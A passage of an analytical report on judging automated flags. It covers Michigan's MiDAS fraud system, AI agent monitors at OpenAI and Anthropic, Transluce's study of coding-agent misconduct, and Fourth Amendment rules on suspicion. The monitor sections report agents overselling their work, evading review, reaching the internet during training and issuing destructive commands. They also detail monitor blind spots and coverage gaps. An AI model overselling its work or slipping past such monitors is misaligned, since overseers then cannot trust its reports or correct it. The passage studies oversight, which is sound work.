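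Torres and colleagues compared this system with simpler ones on artificial data. Their main dataset has 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, generated by a statistical model of a real bank's records.

| System | Escalated alerts that were suspicious | Suspicious alerts escalated | Citations that existed | Sentences supported by the cited evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and thresholds | 18% | 78% | – | – |
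| Machine learning on the network of transactions | 46% | 71% | – | – |
| Language model, alert and transactions only | 31% | 60% | 62% | 54% |
| Language model with an evidence bundle | 49% | 73% | 96% | 83% |
| Same, with tests of the stated reasons | 53% | 75% | 98% | 88% |

The evidence bundle made the biggest difference, but the comparison can't show that having to cite evidence improved the decisions, because the model with the bundle also had more information, such as the customer's profile and past cases. The network model, which writes no reasons, was almost as accurate as the language model with the bundle. Adding the tests of stated reasons raised precision by only four percentage points but made the explanations more faithful. When the researchers removed a critical piece of evidence, the explanation changed appropriately 76% of the time, compared with 57% without the tests.

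Even in the full system, 47% of escalated alerts were harmless, while 98% of citations were valid. An investigator could therefore confirm every citation in an explanation and the customer could still be innocent. The support measure checks whether the names and numbers in a sentence appear in the cited record, and a harmless payment to a cousin abroad can pass that test as easily as a criminal one. Citations do help the investigator quickly find the relevant records and reject false claims about them. How much time that would save on real cases is unknown, because the test used synthetic alerts and measured the system's output, not investigators' decisions.

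### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud, decide cases and collect penalties. The state had borrowed billions of dollars to pay benefits after the 2008 recession, and its auditor had found that the agency might be missing millions in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

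A December 2020 opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes how MiDAS worked. It looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and what claimants had told the agency. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Although MiDAS had no way of determining intent, it automatically found that anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, had committed fraud on purpose. Some answers led to the same finding even if the claimant also said the mistake was unintentional.

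The system then billed the claimant for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency took their tax refunds and then their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped claiming benefits in June 2013, got an email about a questionnaire in May 2014 and didn't respond. A year later the agency billed her for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

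The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and later reviewed its decisions. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for findings that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
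| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of this review. By then the state had checked 22,427 cases and found that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The computer alone had handled those cases, so the 93% doesn't apply to every accusation. The number of people accused is also often misreported. The state's final count was 49,910 people with fraud cases from the period, some with more than one, and it included people whose fraud findings were right. Carr, however, writes that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

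### A bad detector or a bad use of one

Some of the errors were in the detection. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency sometimes discovered later that the claimant hadn't earned them during the weeks they claimed benefits. Suppose somebody earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other nine. If an agency spreads the wages evenly over the 13 weeks, the person appears to have earned $400 a week while claiming to be out of work. Better data on when the wages were earned would remove that flag.

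In most of the reversed cases, though, the state says that the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. If that is right, at least about 65% of the 62,784 findings were correct about the overpayment, while only about 30% stood as findings of fraud. The software was much better at finding overpayments than its reputation suggests, and the agency's mistake was to treat an overpayment as proof that the claimant had lied.

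Even the computer's findings of fraud could have been useful as leads. The review upheld about 15% of them, whereas only 0.89% of bare flags are correct in the million-trajectory example. If an employee's phone call costs $20 and might recover an overpayment as large as Cahoo's $7,095, the call is worthwhile whenever the chance of recovery is above about 0.3%. The same reasoning does not extend to penalties, because for every finding the review upheld, the agency had imposed penalties in between five and six cases where it later withdrew the accusation.

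The questionnaire was a poor second check because failing to answer it was weak evidence of guilt. Hypothetically, if 70% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent didn't reply, a missing reply would raise the odds of guilt by less than 20%. Many innocent people had good reasons not to reply. Forms went to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer used, and the redesigned form didn't include a warning that failing to respond would count as fraud. By contrast, a card issuer can safely treat silence as a "no" because the customer can try the purchase again the next day.

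MiDAS also gave reasons. Cahoo's first notice stated that she had left her job voluntarily, which was specific enough to check. But it explained only why the agency thought she had been overpaid. In a second notice, the agency accused her of intentionally misleading it, without explaining why it believed that. The first notice would have satisfied a rule that every flag must come with a reason, unless the rule also required the reason to support the finding that led to the penalty.

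Even when an investigator was involved, 44% of findings were reversed. The project's consultants had recommended that the computer propose decisions for an examiner to review, but staff could decide cases by following the same logic trees as the software. Their errors were therefore probably not independent of the software's, which may explain the reversals. The rate was lower than for findings without an investigator, which suggests that investigators helped, but the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases.

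### The lawsuits

The agency was slow to correct its mistakes. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and appealed on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). In September 2015 the agency accepted that he had been eligible for his benefits and had hidden nothing, and returned the money. Others suffered losses that a refund couldn't undo, including the foreclosures, repossessed cars and bankruptcies that Carr describes.

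Bauserman and others sued the state in 2015. Four years later the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded many of those accused. In July 2022 the court ruled that the plaintiffs could seek damages for the alleged violation of their right to due process, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022). A judge approved the settlement in January 2024. Carr puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, or an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees.

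A separate federal lawsuit against officials and contractors was less successful. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and the procedures they challenged offered several protections before the state took away any benefits. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that those procedures violated clearly established law, which is a narrower conclusion than that MiDAS was fair.

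Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The ban would have covered the 40,195 cases that the program decided alone. It would have helped less in the other 22,589, which involved an investigator, unless the investigator had to look for evidence of intent that the computer didn't have.

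## Records from monitors of deployed AI agents

Few companies have published what their monitors find when checking deployed AI agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), a critique from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), names only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that have released information about after-the-fact monitoring of the agents they use internally. The two companies' figures give some idea of how often monitors raise flags, but much less of how often those flags are correct.

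### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can reach the company's source code and internal systems. In March 2026, the company described a monitor that reads these agents' sessions after they have acted. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Unlike auto mode's monitor, it also read the agent's explanations. These might mislead the monitor, but they might also reveal an intention that the actions alone would not.

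OpenAI also has several models review each trajectory, including older ones, partly in case a model is less likely to report a copy of itself. Models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes, so the extra reviews probably help less than they would if the models' mistakes were independent.

The monitor sorts its alerts by severity. The highest level is for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which an agent consistently pursues a hidden goal. More severe cases go to a person within 30 minutes. By then the agent has acted, so review can limit the damage but can't prevent the first harmful step. The trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster system could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

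In its first five months, the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories, according to IT Brief UK, another trade news site. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level.

### What an alert rate can show

If "tens of millions" means between 10 and 90 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert on one in 10,000 to one in 90,000 trajectories. It raised about seven of these alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully. OpenAI's monitor raised at most about 100 alerts per million trajectories, compared with 10,089 flags per million in the million-trajectory example.

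With the symbols used earlier, the alert rate $a$ is

$$a = bd + (1-b)\alpha,$$

where $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate. False alarms can't outnumber all alarms, so the false-positive rate for moderate alerts was at most about 0.01%. That is a strong result, since in the worked example a rate that low raised precision from 0.89% to about 47%. But one equation can't determine three unknowns. Suppose the monitor read 20 million trajectories and raised exactly 1,000 alerts. All of these cases fit:

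| Harmful trajectories | Correct alerts | Harmful trajectories missed | Precision | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 950 | 9,050 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 1.9% | 5% |

The deliberate tests make precision even harder to judge. An alert on a staged attack is correct, but it is weak evidence of how accurate alerts are on ordinary work. If 700 of the 1,000 alerts came from tests and 100 of the other 300 were for real misconduct, precision would be 80% overall but 33% on ordinary work.

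OpenAI offers one piece of evidence about misses: the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. GovAI objects in its critique that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The number of reports also matters, since even 300 without a miss would show only that the monitor misses less than about 1% of the cases that people notice. The absence of any alert at the highest level is also inconclusive, because it could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor can't recognise scheming.

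Monitors also miss problems in traffic they don't cover. OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports that METR later estimated that 99.2% of traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring, compared with roughly 75% to 94% of another kind of internal agent traffic. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs on its stronger models, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves.

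### From the first flag to a human decision

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but this rate is only an upper limit on how often a human reviewer sees them, because later filters can discard flagged transcripts. GovAI's critique points out that Anthropic doesn't report how many synthetic attacks reach a reviewer.

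The share of attacks that end in a human decision to act is a product of four numbers:

$$\text{share acted on} = c \times d \times f \times r,$$

where $c$ is the share of attacks that occur in monitored traffic, $d$ the share of those that the monitor flags, $f$ the share of correct flags that survive the filters and $r$ the share of the survivors that reviewers escalate. Suppose $c$ is 95% and $d$ is 90%. Auto mode's reasoning stage kept 89% of correct flags on overeager actions, and Bono's phishing analysts confirmed 88% of correct "malicious" verdicts. With those figures for $f$ and $r$, reviewers would escalate 67% of attacks. The borrowed figures come from other tasks, but they show how four respectable rates can combine into a mediocre one.

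The filters matter especially for unexplained flags, because a language model that checks the transcript for problems will mostly discard flags it can't explain. An outsider who knows only $d$ can't tell how many of the discarded flags were correct.

GovAI's critique recommends that companies:

- report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
- report what fraction of synthetic attacks the whole system sends to human review;
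- report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate;
- report the time between an attack and its detection;
- make synthetic attacks resemble the real ones they stand for.

The fourth recommendation would fill a gap in OpenAI's published targets. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity, but this target doesn't cover the time before detection. If detection takes six hours, an alert issued six and a half hours after the attack would still meet the target.

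The last recommendation is hard to follow because nobody has a collection of real attacks by scheming agents to copy. After outside testers attacked auto mode and Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on the testers' synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic's agent would do unprompted. Such a test could overstate the miss rate if real misconduct is clumsier, or understate it if real misconduct looks more like ordinary work.

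None of the five recommendations covers the number of false alarms, so a company could send every synthetic attack to human review by sending everything there. Reviewers would probably escalate a smaller share of the attacks as they tired, but only if the company tested them at their normal workload. Reviewers who knew that a batch contained synthetic attacks might escalate all of them. Publishing how many harmless cases reach reviewers for each real problem would close this loophole and show whether the filters remove enough harmless cases to justify the attacks they discard.

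If a developer publishes coverage figures, a model with hidden aims might learn how closely the developer watches it. But such a model could assume that someone reads everything, and outsiders can't compare companies without the figures.

In October 2026, OpenAI said it evaluates its newer monitoring system in several ways, including with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. These methods could supply most of the numbers in the critique. The audits could also reveal cases that both the monitor and employees missed, if they include a random sample of unflagged sessions.

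### Auto mode in everyday use

Anthropic has published a comparison based on real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged the sessions for review, and all of them came from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

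Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

It's tempting to read this as evidence that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. But the percentages describe flagged sessions, and the harm rate among all sessions also depends on how many the pipeline flagged. If $p$ is the share of flagged sessions with serious harm, $a$ the share of sessions flagged and $d$ the share of harmful sessions that get flagged, the overall harm rate $h$ is

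$$h = \frac{p\,a}{d}.$$

Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, 63 in each did serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all of those. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would have done serious harm, even though such harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in either mode.

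The flag rates could easily differ. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, so a session may contain more actions that could trigger a false alarm. The pipeline may also flag a session because the agent attempted something dangerous that auto mode then blocked. Such a session adds to the flagged total but not to the harm, so auto mode's success in blocking the action lowers the 2.4% figure. Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do damage, so auto mode might look even better if Anthropic compared harm per action. These effects work in different directions, and the published figures aren't enough to separate them.

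Users also chose their own mode, so people with riskier projects may have preferred one over the other. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 43% had rules broad enough to allow practically any program. Some harm in the manual approval sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody approved individually. This makes the comparison a better test of auto mode against the permission system as people use it than against careful human review.

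Even so, the result agrees with Anthropic's experiment on paid testers, which didn't select commands by whether they had been flagged. There, the monitor blocked many more of the dangerous commands than people refused. The production data is some evidence that the monitor's advantage isn't confined to staged commands, but it can't show how large that advantage is.

Anthropic also cites the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, as evidence that the monitor is "doing real work". Like OpenAI's 1,000 alerts, this figure counts alerts whether or not they were correct. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured on its own staff's actions, false alarms alone would cause a block in about 10% of harmless sessions with only 26 judged actions each.

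Individual cases are better evidence that some blocks were right. In a long session at Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors during training jobs. Auto mode stopped the commands before they ran. In this incident and two others Anthropic describes, the agent then found a safer method or asked the user.

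### Misconduct in real coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) used a language model to look for misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions. Most of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. The study measured overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than the record supports, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a review of its work without the user's permission.

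| Sessions | Behaviour | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

To count as severe, a case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code. Severe cases were so rare that false positives could easily outnumber real ones. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of harmless SWE-chat sessions as severe, it would produce about 50 false cases of monitor evasion, more than half of the roughly 95 it found.

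Transluce therefore made severe verdicts hard to reach. The judge, Claude Opus 5, followed written instructions with worked examples. It had to write out its analysis and quote evidence from the transcript before giving a verdict. It also had to disregard honest mistakes when judging severity and answer "no" if the transcript left the matter unclear. The researchers tested early versions of the instructions on 100 random sessions. They spot-checked the severe verdicts, compared the results with a small set of sessions they had labelled by hand, and rewrote the instructions where the judge went wrong. After several rounds, they gave every severe case to a model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the best case for the agent's innocence and then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers read the cases where the two models disagreed and revised the instructions again.

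This is close to requiring a checkable reason for every flag and having a sceptic test it. It works well for a study of past sessions, where nobody is waiting for a verdict and a missed case does no further damage, but it misses an unknown number of cases. Transluce found it especially hard to catch an agent that misleads by omission, because no single step shows the fault and the judge has to check the whole transcript to confirm that an action never happened. It decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons. A rule that accepted only flags with quotable evidence would be poor at catching the same kinds of misconduct.

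Severity was also hard to judge from a transcript alone, because Transluce couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered without the full codebase. Some users seemed content with what the judge counted as evasion, since they gave an agent more work after seeing it skip a review. The line between misconduct and a shortcut the user welcomes was as unclear here as it was for the students in *DelegationBench*.

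Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion (41) came from one user's sessions. Without them, the rate would fall from 1.9% to roughly 1.1%. That user's sessions contained explicit instructions about code review, while many other sessions required no review, so the agents may have had more rules to break. A high flag rate can therefore be a sign of a careful user, and an operator that ranked its teams by flags per session might investigate the teams with the best rules.

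In SWE-chat, the rate of monitor evasion rated severe is at least 190 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. The two monitors covered different agents and users and defined misconduct differently, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's monitor misses a lot. Raw alert rates mean little without a definition of what counts as an alert.

### What companies do about a serious alert

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then took 2.5 hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It is unclear how much of that time OpenAI spent deciding and how much it spent shutting the job down. If this alert fell under OpenAI's 30-minute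 rule, announced in August, the job ran about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. When the pause began, staff had a reason in the sense used here, because they could point to an agent that had reached the internet when it shouldn't have. They didn't yet fully understand the cause, and waiting until they did would have left the same weakness open to other agents.

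OpenAI has since automated part of the response. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), if the monitoring system detects that a model in research has reached the internet, it pages security staff and stops the job without waiting for them. The trigger is a specific event that someone can check in the network records, so the flag comes with a minimal reason, even though nobody reads it before the job stops.

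Other triggers leave more to the monitor's judgment. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a monitor that reads the reasoning and actions of a model in training and, depending on the risk, either raises an alert or pauses the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, OpenAI's central stopping system. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is working to remove. The process is the same whether or not anyone has given a reason for the stop.

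The 35 seconds don't include the time OpenAI takes to decide. In the September incident, a faster shutdown would have helped only if the shutdown itself caused the delay. Stopping the model's output also can't undo commands the agent has already issued.

Neither the 30-minute rule nor the automatic stop requires a stated reason first. Under the 30-minute rule, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show that the flag is false. An alert that reaches staff will often come with some explanation, though, because the later layers of OpenAI's system examine the agent's actions and reasoning.

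Once OpenAI's own staff use a model for everyday work, the company generally requires those who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user. After public release, OpenAI relies partly on retrospective investigations, in which AI agents and people look for misuse across several accounts. The responses become less drastic as more people depend on the model, although the possible harm doesn't shrink. One plausible explanation is that stopping a public product by mistake interrupts a customer rather than delaying a research experiment.

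Anthropic's auto mode comes closer to requiring a reason, because its monitor generates written reasoning before confirming a block. But nobody has to check that reasoning before the block takes effect. In auto mode, Anthropic has also removed the user's power to authorise sending code or secrets outside their environment. A user who thinks such a block is mistaken can't get it lifted by explaining why, and has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

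OpenAI asks for explanations mainly after it has acted. It investigates any failure of its safeguards, even if it did no harm, and discloses the incident publicly where it considers that possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements about whether to publish.

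## Legal rules on acting on suspicion

A US police officer must already know facts that justify stopping a person in the street before making the stop. This rule comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. The amendment doesn't bind a company that interrupts its own software, and OpenAI can stop one of its own agents first and look for the explanation afterwards. But judges and scholars have argued for decades about acting on suspicions that nobody can explain, and many of their arguments also apply to unexplained flags from AI monitors.

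### Specific facts and hunches

In 1963, according to Citizendium's *Terry v. Ohio*, the Cleveland detective Martin McFadden saw John Terry and another man take turns walking past a jeweller's window about a dozen times and then talk to a third man. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he stopped them, patted down Terry's clothes and found a gun. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that he had acted lawfully. An officer may briefly stop someone without enough evidence for an arrest, but needs more than a hunch and must be able to point to specific facts that make the suspicion reasonable.

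In Terry v. Ohio, no single walk past the store window was suspicious, but Detective McFadden could describe the pattern, and a judge who had never seen the street could decide whether it justified the stop. McFadden needed no justification for watching the men before the stop, because watching people in public doesn't interfere with them. Logging a flag or sending it to a second check is similar because it doesn't interrupt the agent's work.

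The law requires stronger grounds for greater intrusions. Police can stop a person on reasonable suspicion, and can frisk them if there are also grounds to think they are armed. An arrest or a full search requires probable cause, which the Supreme Court has described as a "fair probability", according to Congressional Digest's *Florida v. Harris*. Police usually need to get a warrant from a judge before searching a home.

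The expected-cost rule also requires a higher probability when a mistaken action does more harm, but the Court refuses to say what probability is enough. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found drugs in a car with three men in it and arrested all three when nobody admitted owning the drugs. Joseph Pringle, one of the three, argued that a one-in-three chance was too low for an arrest. The Court upheld his arrest because the men were plausibly in business together, and so avoided deciding whether a one-in-three chance would be enough.

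These legal standards differ from the proposal that only the more severe interventions should need a reason. *Terry* requires specific facts even for a brief stop, and more severe interventions require facts that point more strongly to a crime.

### A dog's alert

Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck in Florida and noticed that Harris was nervous and had an open can of beer. Harris refused a search, so Wheetley led his dog, Aldo, around the truck, and Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the door handle. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine. When he later stopped Harris again, Aldo gave another alert, but the search turned up nothing of interest, according to the State of Tennessee's *Florida v. Harris*, a legal update for police.

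The Florida Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must always produce a drug-sniffing dog's field records, including its false alerts. In *Florida v. Harris*, Justice Kagan (2013) rejected that requirement for a unanimous US Supreme Court. Field records miss many errors because officers don't usually search the cars that a dog passes over. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the dog wrong either, since the drugs may be well hidden or may have left a smell behind. Controlled tests avoid these problems because the trainer knows where the drugs are. If a dog has done well in such tests, its alert can normally justify a search. The defendant still "must have an opportunity to challenge" the evidence of reliability, as quoted by EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case.

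Kagan's point about field records is the selective labels problem, which controlled tests solve. But a dog's precision (the share of its alerts that are correct), like a monitor's, will be lower on the road than in the test if a smaller share of cars on the road contain drugs. For a dog that alerts to 95% of cars with drugs and 5% of cars without, precision falls from 95% when half the cars contain drugs to 16% when one in 100 does. If officers bring out the dog only for drivers who already seem suspicious, and one in ten of those has drugs, precision is 68%. An officer's ordinary observations can therefore make a dog much more useful by raising the base rate, but nothing raises the base rate for a monitor that reads every trajectory.

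If every empty search might be explained by hidden drugs or a lingering smell, no field record can be strong evidence that a dog is unreliable. An operator could also excuse a bad AI monitor this way, by supposing that the agent had hidden the evidence.

*Harris* is a weaker precedent for acting on unexplained flags than it appears, because Aldo's alert conveyed more than a bare score does. It indicated drugs at the door handle, and that category and location together made a minimal reason, even though nobody could say what in Aldo's nose or brain had produced the alert. A probe that gives only a score of 0.91 provides less information. However, Wheetley could check the alert only by searching the truck, which was the intrusion he had to justify, while an engineer can check "credential access at action 212" by reading a log that the company already holds.

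### Probable or plausible

A machine could be more accurate than a drug-sniffing dog and give even less explanation. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, asks whether police may search a car because a model that is right 80% of the time predicts that it contains drugs. When people have offered such statistical evidence, courts have consistently found it too general.

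Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagines a similar tool, the Contraband Detector, which uses more than a hundred variables to find homes with illegal weapons and displays only an address. He argues that a judge should refuse a warrant based on its output even if 80% of the addresses are right, because police must offer a plausible account of wrongdoing, meaning one that explains the known facts better than the best innocent account does. Suppose that 80% of homes using ten times the normal amount of electricity have turned out to be drug factories. The reason for suspicion is easy to understand, but high use has many innocent causes, and a judge cannot tell from the meter reading alone whether one of them applies to a particular home.

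He finds this kind of reasoning in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989). Andrew Sokolow had paid $2,100 in $20 bills for two plane tickets, flown from Honolulu to Miami for a 48-hour stay, checked no luggage and seemed nervous. His telephone number was listed under a different name. Each fact could be innocent, but the Court thought together they justified stopping him. At the hearing, Justice Stevens asked what would have happened on Super Bowl weekend, when a short trip to Miami would have had an obvious innocent explanation.

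*Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (Rich, 2016) examines software that singles out people likely to be committing crimes. In Brennan-Marquez's summary, Rich argues that such software can't account for the "whole picture" because it considers only the kinds of information its designers gave it, while a person can always take a new fact into account. Brennan-Marquez thinks such objections will weaken as the software improves, so he bases his own argument on values other than accuracy. One concern is that a tool might rely on race or religion. Another is that if it lists 1,000 homes, police who can get a warrant for any of them can choose whom to search.

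But accuracy also matters, because bad predictions hurt innocent people. Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, argues that better predictions would mean fewer innocent people stopped and searched. Searching the 1,000 homes would disturb 200 innocent households and find 800 with weapons. When a federal judge examined New York's stop-and-frisk programme in 2013, only 6% of stops had led to an arrest. At that rate, police would need about 13,300 stops to make 800 arrests, and about 12,500 of those stops would not lead to an arrest. Explaining the reasons for those 12,500 stops would be little comfort to the people stopped. The totals aren't directly comparable, though, because a home search is far more intrusive than a stop.

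Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, replies that people can learn a lot about a black box by testing it. For example, an auditor can change the race in the input, allowing for other variables that go with it, and see whether the prediction changes. He also argues that an explanation has to answer a specific worry. When police act on anonymous tips, courts worry that the tipster is lying, so they ask for signs of reliability rather than how the tipster worked out that a crime was under way. For software, the equivalent evidence would be its past accuracy and an audit. Selbst still wants a judge involved, mainly to notice facts that the model lacks, such as the Super Bowl.

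Selbst has the stronger argument about accuracy and bias, at least where auditors have access to the system. Testing doesn't resolve the worry about discretion, because police can still choose whom to search from a perfectly audited list. Explanations are one way to limit that discretion, but police could also search every listed home or draw lots. An operator with more flags than it can handle could also draw lots.

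### Reasons made up afterwards

A duty to give reasons may produce only the appearance of them. In the New York case, officers most often ticked "furtive movements" and "high crime area" as reasons on their forms. One officer testified that a furtive movement could include "changing direction" or "walking in a certain way". Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Sokolow*, cited earlier cases in which agents had found it suspicious that a passenger left the plane first, last or in the middle.

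Selbst suspects that even honest reasons often come after the suspicion. An officer may react to a man's clothes or skin colour as well as the package he is carrying, then mention only the package in court. Selbst argues that in *Sokolow* the judges put the story together themselves, and that nobody had to explain why those facts indicated drug dealing. Similarly, the reasons a monitor gives may not be what drove its verdict.

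The law partly guards against hindsight by judging a stop on the facts the officer had at the time, so finding a gun can't justify the stop afterward. Operators of AI monitors can enforce this rule more strictly than courts can, because a reviewer can use timestamped logs to confirm that the cited action came before the flag, and the software can store the monitor's reason before anyone investigates.

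Operators can also check stored reasons against outcomes. The New York judge found that 36% of the stop reports named no suspected crime, and Brennan-Marquez argues that the low arrest rate cast further doubt on the reasons officers gave. An operator could calculate precision separately for each reason its monitor uses. If "credential access" is right 30% of the time and "unusual command pattern" 1% of the time, the second phrase, like "furtive movements", supplies a reason for suspicion but little evidence of wrongdoing.

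### What reasons are for

Brennan-Marquez illustrates several purposes with one example. Police search Lyra's flat for a gambling den and find nothing. In one version, a supervisor tells her that neighbours had reported streams of visitors, and that the flat's layout and position near the back door would suit gamblers. Lyra had been on holiday while her younger brother used the flat for parties. In the other version, the supervisor can say only that a tool flagged her address and that it is right 80% of the time.

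With the explained search, the police can see that they mistook parties for gambling, and Lyra can answer the accusation by saying who the visitors were. If she had known only the tool's success rate, all she could have done was insist that hers was one of the 20% of cases the tool gets wrong.

Requiring officers to give reasons also restrains them. Officers who expect to justify a search tend to prepare it more carefully, and their explanations let the public see which crimes and neighbourhoods they concentrate on. The remaining purpose of requiring reasons is to show respect for the suspect. Brennan-Marquez quotes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought it unjust to jail someone on a judgment about a class of people, "however accurate", because it denies that person equal respect as an individual.

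### When the suspect is software

Exposing errors matters as much for a flagged agent as it does for Lyra. But for an agent, the reason for a flag is a means to better decisions, so a well-tested score can sometimes replace it. Goldberg's *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry* argues that courts can and should quantify the reliability of dogs, face recognition and DNA matching. *Probable Cause Pluralism* proposes judging different kinds of suspicion by different methods. An operator could likewise judge a probe by its validated error rates and a text monitor partly by whether its statements match the log.

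An agent's answer to an accusation may be informative, but the agent has no evident right to a hearing. It may also persuade a monitor to excuse misconduct, which is why Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's monitor. Someone else can argue for the agent's innocence instead. When police apply for a warrant, the suspect is absent, and Brennan-Marquez expects the judge to imagine the strongest innocent explanation of events. Transluce similarly asked a language model for the best defence of each agent accused of severe misconduct.

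People are also entitled to know in advance what the law forbids. Selbst points out that this entitlement covers which acts are crimes, not which innocent acts look criminal to the police. If people knew which innocent acts looked criminal, they might avoid them. An operator can likewise tell its agents that they may not read production passwords, but withhold which patterns raise the monitor's score. Agents would then have less reason to avoid harmless commands and less information to help them evade detection.

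Concerns about restraining power and respecting individuals have less force when a company pauses its own AI agent. The company isn't exercising power over a citizen, and pausing a program that can resume unharmed doesn't obviously wrong it, even if some AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally. It would be outrageous to search someone's home on a 0.89% chance of harm, but pausing an agent on that level of suspicion is easier to justify.

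### When a flag also falls on a person

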